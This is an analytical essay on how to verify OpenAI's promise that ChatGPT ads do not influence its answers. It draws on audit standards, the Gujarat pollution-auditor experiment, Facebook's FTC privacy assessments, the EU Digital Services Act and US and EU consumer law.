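On 24 December 2025, The Information reported that some OpenAI employees had discussed giving sponsored information "preferential treatment" in ChatGPT's responses, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025). They had also discussed a notice that the results included sponsored ones. Some mockups put ads in a sidebar or, according to Futurism's *Captive Audience*, did not show them until the user's second prompt. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI explores ways to make money from ChatGPT with conversational ads* (2025) reported that the plans were at an early stage.

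About three weeks later, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers. Discussing a bad idea and rejecting it would not breach that promise, and may be a sign that the company works well. The records of that decision would be some of the best evidence an auditor could get. OpenAI is less likely to reconsider sponsored answers if it rejected them because they would harm users than if it rejected them because the technology wasn't ready.

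Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how its models were built and priced, resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the first ads appeared. In a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit* (2026), she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but feared that advertising would give the company strong reasons to override them later. She also worried that advertisers could exploit what people had confided to ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs. She did not accuse the company of slanting answers, and according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she did not object to advertising as such.

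Hitzig proposed three remedies. Businesses that profit from AI could pay extra to subsidise free access for everyone else, which would reduce the need for ads. If a company did sell ads, an independent body could have binding power over how the company used people's conversations. Or users could put their data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. She cited German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards, as a partial precedent for shared control. Her proposals mostly concern personal data, so they alone would not stop revenue goals from influencing training. But a body with binding power could also appoint the officer who blocks releases, and management could not easily remove that body.

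Altman had answered similar fears a few days earlier, when OpenAI's rival Anthropic ran commercials showing assistants slipping ads into their advice. He wrote that OpenAI would obviously never run ads that way, because its users would reject them. That is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT will put blatant ads in its answers, but it is less reassuring about a subtle slant, since most people in Salvi and colleagues' experiment did not notice when a chatbot was steering them.

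### Whether an ad-free pledge is easier to check

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and of advertisers' influence. Much of this promise is easier to verify than OpenAI's, because a company with no advertisers doesn't need a firewall against them. Users can see whether ads appear, and an auditor can check that the company has no advertising income, ad sales team or ad auction, and no advertising data that could leak into training.

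The auditor would still have to read the contracts behind other payments, because a company could call a paid placement a "partnership". Anthropic also sells subscriptions and charges businesses for usage, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in it. A researcher could test whether Claude recommends Amazon's and Google's cloud services more often than it should, but would face the same problem of finding a fair baseline. The firewall would have to separate model staff from the people who deal with large customers and investors.

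The pledge could also change. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever reconsidered, and that it was interested in having Claude handle purchases for users. Commissions on those purchases would not break a pledge about ads. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that companies selling premium subscriptions will need to make commitments and keep them "consistently and verifiably". An ad-free company needs nearly as much checking as one that sells ads if the claim being verified is the broadest one, about revenue of any kind.

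### What staff know without an instruction

Dischler's email of May 2019 shows a kind of pressure that a firewall can't block. He pointed out that another fall in Google's share price would be bad for morale in "all of our teams trying to live in high cost areas", though he gave the Chrome team no orders and worried about poisoning its culture. Google pays its staff partly in shares, so they had a personal interest in ad revenue even if their bonuses weren't tied to it.

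The bank settlement left the same gap, because it banned paying analysts according to banking revenue but allowed their pay to depend on the whole firm's results. OpenAI's employees also own shares, and it would be hard to hire good researchers without offering any. A firewall can stop an advertising executive from telling an engineer to favour sponsors, but the engineer will still know that the company earns money from advertising.

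An auditor can look for the effects of that knowledge in decisions that cost the company money. OpenAI could list every change in the past year that staff expected to help users but reduce ad revenue, and record whether each went ahead. If OpenAI released 18 of 20 such changes, its staff would have good reason to believe that the company meant what it said. An empty list would be worrying, because people may have stopped proposing such changes. Staff could also be asked anonymously each year, as the advertising business grows, whether they would expect such a change to go ahead.

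Even if a firewall passes all these checks, the model's answers may still be biased. Researchers tested whether the bank settlement had worked by studying the analysts' ratings, which anyone could compare with the banks' client lists. An auditor of an AI company would similarly have to test the model's answers and also check the rules for the people who made it.

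## Independent audits and the legal force behind them

Few people who rely on ChatGPT will ever see its training records or how its staff's bonuses are decided. An outside auditor could examine both, test the answers, and publish a signed opinion on whether a company's stated claim meets defined criteria. Accountants already write such opinions, called attestations, about companies' data security and carbon emissions, but no AI company is known to have published one about whether advertising influences its answers.

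### What the company would claim

No auditor could honestly attest to the bare sentence "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", because it sets no period, baseline or threshold. OpenAI would have to put forward something narrower, such as this invented claim:

> These statements cover logged-in adults using ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in the United States from 1 January to 30 June 2027. No program that prepared the chat model's input read advertisers' bids, budgets or spending, or any ad that the user had not shared. We did not use ad views, clicks, revenue or advertisers' purchase data to train the chat models, score their answers, filter their training data or choose between them. Switching a company's ads on raised its chance of being recommended by less than one percentage point, on average, across 500 shopping questions that the auditor wrote.

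Readers should first check what such a claim leaves out. This one doesn't cover other countries, subscribers to the more expensive plans, or income from subscriptions and commissions. It also limits only the average effect, so the effect on an individual question could exceed that limit.

The criteria are the rules for deciding whether the claim is true. They would define "advertiser" and "recommendation", for example, and state that the whole confidence interval must fall below one point. If the company writes the criteria alone, it can choose ones it knows it will pass. It could count a recommendation only when ChatGPT calls a product "the best", which would leave most influence unmeasured. The company should therefore publish the criteria before the auditor starts work.

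### How much checking an opinion represents

An auditor can check the design of a control on a single day, for instance by confirming that the service that writes answers has no password for the ad database. To find out whether the control worked for six months, the auditor has to sample permissions, software releases and logs from the whole period. Accountants' reports on technology companies' security, called SOC 2 reports, are either Type 1, which covers design on one date, or Type 2, which also covers operation over a period. A Type 1 report would be of little use here because OpenAI changes ChatGPT so often.

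Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to state that the claim is correct "in all material respects", meaning that any errors are too small to matter. This is a high standard but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, they do less work, often mainly interviews and analysis, and state only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. This conclusion can sound stronger than it is, because an auditor who checks very little will usually find nothing wrong.

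Any deliberate instruction to favour an advertiser would matter, however small, whereas an accountant can ignore a $500 error in a billion-dollar company's books.

The report should list any evidence the auditor requested but did not get. If the gap is serious, the auditor should qualify the opinion or decline to give one. The report should also list exceptions, the occasions when a control failed. A report with no exceptions would be a little suspicious for a service as large and changeable as ChatGPT.

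Companies usually share full SOC 2 audit reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. OpenAI made its promise to the public, so the public should be able to read any audit of it, including the claim, the criteria, the methods, the exceptions and the auditor's full opinion.

### An opinion an auditor could sign

Suppose the auditor had good access and found one small leak. An honest opinion on the invented claim might read:

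> In our opinion, the statement about the model's input was correct in all material respects, except that a software error put ad text into 0.02 per cent of inputs from 9 to 11 March. In our opinion, the statement about recommendations was correct. We switched 40 companies' ads on and off at random, and estimate that the ads raised the companies' chance of a recommendation by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.7 to 0.9. We give limited assurance on the statement about training. We read the training logs and launch reviews and interviewed 30 staff, and found nothing to suggest that the statement is wrong, but we could not confirm that the logs were complete. We give no opinion on whether the answers would be the same if OpenAI sold no ads, or on the influence of any other revenue.

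This would be far better evidence than anything OpenAI has published. But a press release saying "Auditors confirm that ads don't influence ChatGPT" would be false, because the auditors declined to give an opinion on most of what that implies.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who might lose a client by reporting a problem has a reason to leave it out. The effect of this incentive is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what the auditor should have reported. Pollution is an exception, since a second team can measure it again.

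*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to submit yearly reports from outside auditors. The plants hired and paid the private auditors in the study. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, some plants could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

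The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In each region they randomly assigned half the plants to a new scheme, which changed four things at once. All four could be adapted to AI companies:

| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for an AI company |
| --- | --- |
| The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random | A regulator assigns the auditor |
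| A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work | AI companies pay a levy into a fund, which pays the auditor |
| Another team repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced | Another team repeats a fifth of the tests, on saved requests and fresh questions |
| In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings | The auditor earns more when the repeated tests agree |

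Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new scheme, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to file a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully about the plants in the new scheme, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants in the new scheme then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest cutting the most.

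Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the changes were responsible for the results, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a regulator that punished the worst offenders, whereas only a handful of companies run leading AI assistants and perhaps as few firms could audit them. Randomly assigning auditors would be less valuable with so few to choose from. Repeating a sample of the tests should work just as well, provided the company keeps the records.

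### Facebook's clean reports

An audit with the wrong scope is inadequate even if the government orders it and a famous accounting firm carries it out. In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about privacy. The resulting order banned further misrepresentations, including about how much access outsiders had to users' information, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. It also required an outside assessment every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as the assessor, the Daily Herald reported.

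PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance. But Facebook's executives had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misappropriated users' data, according to CBS News. Later estimates put the number of users affected at up to 87 million. It isn't clear whether Facebook told PwC, though PwC could also have learned of it from a Guardian report published in December 2015.

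PwC was asked to assess whether the controls in Facebook's privacy programme worked, not to trace where users' data ended up. The data that reached Cambridge Analytica came from a personality quiz. Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect information about the friends of anyone who installed it, so the quiz could gather this data without any control failing. The quiz's maker then passed it to Cambridge Analytica outside Facebook's systems, where Facebook relied largely on developers to keep their promises.

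PwC's first assessment of Facebook, in 2013, had already included a caveat about the phone makers and other device companies that had access to users' data, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. The New York Times later reported that PwC had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether these partners followed its data policies. PwC still gave Facebook a positive conclusion, as it did in all three of its assessments up to 2017. The FTC put a heavily redacted version of the 2017 report online, so outsiders had little chance of spotting such problems.

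Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer who reviewed assessments of this kind in 2018, argued that they weren't really audits and relied too heavily on companies' statements about themselves. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* cited her review and questioned how well an audit can work when Facebook controls the process. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do oversight "on the cheap".

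The FTC seems to have accepted much of this criticism. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order and rewrote its terms. The assessor must now gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on management's word, Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

An audit of ChatGPT could go wrong in the same way. An auditor might correctly find that every control between the ad system and the chat model worked, even though the model still favoured advertisers because of something it learned in training. The invented claim therefore includes a limit on the measured effect as well as statements about the controls. OpenAI should also have to give the auditor a signed list of every suspected breach it knows about.

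### Whether EU law now requires an audit of ChatGPT

ChatGPT will soon face compulsory audits in Europe, but they probably won't cover its promise about ads. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Extra duties apply from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these include yearly risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers. Fines for breaches can reach 6 per cent of global revenue.

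The Act's auditors must give reasonable assurance and grade the company's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. OpenAI will choose and pay its auditor. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, and bars firms that recently sold the company related services. These rules are sensible, but sensible rules did not guarantee reliable audits in Gujarat.

The auditors check compliance with the Act, which does not require an assistant's answers to be independent of advertising. The closest requirement is the risk assessment, in which OpenAI must consider serious risks to the public, including harm to consumer protection, and take account of how it selects and presents ads. An auditor could reasonably ask whether OpenAI had examined the risk that ads slant answers. The auditor's opinion would then be about OpenAI's risk assessment, which might be thorough or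 superficial.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that most conversations may fall outside it. Asking for the names of election candidates would count as search, but discussing whom to vote for might not. On that reading, the Act would cover a mattress recommendation based on a web search, but might not cover the same recommendation if ChatGPT made it without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The Commission will have to settle this through its supervision.

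The ad archive may be more useful than the audit. According to *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has to publish a year's worth of ads by January, with each ad's advertiser, dates, targeting and reach. The archive won't include the answers above the ads or what advertisers paid. But the dates would show when each company started advertising in Europe, and anyone who had saved ChatGPT's answers could then check whether they changed after that.

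OpenAI's first audit report would appear around April 2028 if it follows the timetable of the first services that the EU designated. Those services had to comply from August 2023, and their reports came out in November 2024.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

The most developed proposal for voluntary audits comes from AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify leading AI companies' claims about safety and security. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

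The levels would make audits easier to compare. "Reasonable assurance" describes how confident the auditor is in a claim, but a reader also needs to know how far the auditor had to trust the company's records. One auditor might accept the company's list of training data, while another checks it against computer logs. Both might word their opinions the same way, although only the second would have noticed a missing dataset.

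AVERI's proposal is about safety and security, so someone would have to add criteria for commercial influence. Standards bodies haven't supplied them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, lets a company obtain a certificate for how it manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and handles risks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The certificate shows that an assessor found the management system suitable, but not that anyone measured whether the AI's answers favour the company's customers, much as news organisations can now have their editorial rules certified without anyone checking their stories.

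The Media Rating Council, the American body that accredits measurements of advertising audiences, sends accountants to check how companies count views, so it has the experience to oversee an audit of ChatGPT's ads. But it exists to protect people who buy advertising, and ChatGPT's users would need someone else to represent them.

### What the DoubleVerify and IAS pilots test

OpenAI has invited outside checks of its advertising, but they don't test answer independence, which is one of its Ads Principles. In a post of 5 October 2026, under the heading "Building confidence in alignment with our Ads Principles", OpenAI announced two pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), companies that check the quality of online advertising. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which summarises the post, makes clear that both pilots concern "brand suitability", meaning whether an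 ad appears in a conversation that its buyer would find acceptable.

IAS's chief executive, Lidiane Jones, said the company would assess how OpenAI's safeguards perform "across a broad and evolving range of scenarios" while keeping real conversations private. IAS names three uses for its reports, all of which serve advertisers: checking whether ads meet brands' standards, judging ChatGPT as a place to advertise, and tracking quality over time. IAS has not explained its method or its commercial arrangement with OpenAI, according to *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026). IAS said its trial was already running with selected advertisers, whereas OpenAI said the pilots were still in development.

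DoubleVerify's pilot was also still in development in October, as Rijo reported in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (2026). The company published one result from its other new ChatGPT service, which credits ads with a share of the sales that follow them. Weight Watchers paid 15.3 per cent less per new customer than its benchmark, but DoubleVerify didn't give the spending, the dates or the number of sales. An auditor checking whether ads influence answers should publish much more than that.

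The pilots may benefit users a little. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) restrict ads in conversations that could embarrass a brand and in those where the user may be vulnerable. If IAS tests both, it could catch ads that OpenAI promised not to show to someone in distress. But neither pilot, as described, compares answers with and without advertising. An assistant could recommend its advertisers in every reply and still pass, as long as the ads themselves appeared in conversations where the policy allows them.

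### When a false promise breaks American law

Advertisers who don't trust the checks can take their money elsewhere, but users have to rely more on the law. United States law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long considered a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions.

If OpenAI's claim that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" were false, it would fit the FTC's test for deception well. It is a factual statement made to users, and it plainly matters to someone asking which loan to take. The FTC would not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, so an accidental slant from training could be enough. Promises about intentions are safer for the company. For example, OpenAI's statement that it intends to shape answers around users' benefit, not revenue, would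 be false only if it intended something else.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The agency could therefore ask OpenAI what tests it had run before January 2026, and could have grounds for a case if the answer was inadequate, even if nobody had found a slanted reply. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do and the cost of checking it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes an earlier FTC demand that OpenAI hand over its public statements about its products' accuracy, and notes that the agency had warned AI companies that the ordinary rules on unsubstantiated claims apply to them.

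Even a company that had promised nothing would still have some duties. In June 2002, after a complaint about paid listings, the FTC's staff wrote to search engine companies recommending that they clearly distinguish results with paid rankings from other results. In June 2013, the staff wrote again, to 7 general search engines and 17 specialised ones, because the labels had become harder to notice. The staff said that consumers ordinarily expect results to be ranked by relevance, not payment. They also advised that voice assistants disclose spoken ads aloud.

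The letters state the staff's views and are not binding rules. They also deal with payment by a third party, so they barely apply to a model that picked up a preference for advertisers by accident. The label they recommend also has limits. *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, reports that about half of the participants in its chatbot experiment missed the "Sponsored" link and only two clicked on it. A label would also do nothing to keep OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence the answers at all.

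The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can obtain an order, as it did with Facebook, and seek large penalties if the company later violates it. It has also made companies delete models built from deceptively obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Deletion might be an appropriate remedy for a model trained on advertisers' sales, though deleting ChatGPT's main model would be drastic and OpenAI would certainly fight it.

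### European consumer law

EU law is stricter in two respects. It bans traders outright from giving search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. It also defines ranking as the prominence given to products, whatever technology the trader uses, which looks broad enough to cover an assistant's recommendations. No court is known to have ruled on whether it does.

The other difference is that European courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. An authority that doubted OpenAI's promise could make OpenAI support it without first running thousands of paired tests to prove a slant. In coordinated cases that cover several countries, national authorities can impose fines of at least 4 per cent of the trader's turnover in those countries. Approved consumer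 groups can also sue on behalf of many people, which helps when each person has lost only a few euros.

### Documents that companies have to hand over

The FTC can obtain evidence that researchers can't. It can issue civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, for documents, written answers and testimony, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. It can also order companies to submit reports for a general study. In 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how their chatbots affect children and, among other things, how the companies "monetize user engagement". The order requires a company official to swear to the answers, and that official will probably check a statement about training data more carefully than someone drafting a help page would.

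On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation into possible harm to consumers. Curi first reported the demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), and CBS News also covered them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In demands of more than 50 pages each, the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

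The reported list doesn't include advertising's influence on answers. A request for marketing materials might well cover OpenAI's promise, but the FTC would also need training records and launch reviews to find out whether OpenAI is keeping it. There is no sign that the FTC has asked for those records for that purpose.

State governments have their own consumer laws and can often seek penalties for a first offence. A group of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI in June, and the features under scrutiny included ChatGPT's engagement hooks and agreeable tone, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). These features relate more closely to revenue, because a company that sells ads or subscriptions gains when people keep chatting.

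Members of Congress have shown more direct interest in chatbot ads but have less power to get answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey asked seven AI companies in 2026 what safeguards they had for advertising, but a senator acting alone can't compel a reply. Markey also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would stop chatbots from showing ads to minors. Researchers could check compliance fairly easily with test accounts, but the ban wouldn't protect minors from a slant that the model had learned from adults' purchases.

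Documents that a company is legally forced to hand over are the best evidence of what it knew, but a poor substitute for regular audits. Investigators ask for them when they already suspect something, and the public may wait years to see them, or never see them if the case settles. The emails about Google's search and ad teams took four years to become public.

### The objections of cost and confidentiality

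Audits cost money that could otherwise pay for a better free service. Ji and colleagues built an economic model of a company that sells both ads and subscriptions. In their model, ad revenue can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, and a moderate limit on advertising can leave consumers better off overall than either a ban or no limit. The model doesn't include audits, but the same trade-off applies to any rule that reduces ad revenue.

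The cost of an audit looks manageable for OpenAI, since $10 million a year would be 0.5 per cent of ad revenue of $2 billion. Training extra models without commercial data could cost far more, so an auditor might ask for that only when cheaper tests had found signs of a problem. A $10 million audit could ruin a start-up, but regulators could require audits only of companies above a minimum size, just as the Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

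Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because ChatGPT's logs contain some of the most private things people write. An auditor can avoid reading most of the logs by relying on test accounts and automated searches. OpenAI would also have to keep its advertisers' spending and its own training methods confidential. Financial auditors routinely see secrets of comparable value and sign agreements not to reveal them. Auditors could work on OpenAI's premises without taking copies. Most of the checks require only logs, test results and supervised use of the models.

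Companies can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings, and the redacted Facebook report shows how little the public may learn from an audit. One solution is to agree before the audit begins on what the auditor will publish. Under such an agreement, the auditor could withhold the ranking code but would have to disclose if it contained a factor for ad spending.

OpenAI's lawyers might also object that precise claims are easier to sue over. If the company promises an effect below one percentage point and an auditor finds two, the FTC has a case. A company that thinks this way will prefer promises that nobody can test. Regulators could make precision less risky by reducing penalties for companies that find a breach, publish it and fix it. They could also ask for the evidence behind the broad promises companies have already made, so that vagueness no longer looks safer.
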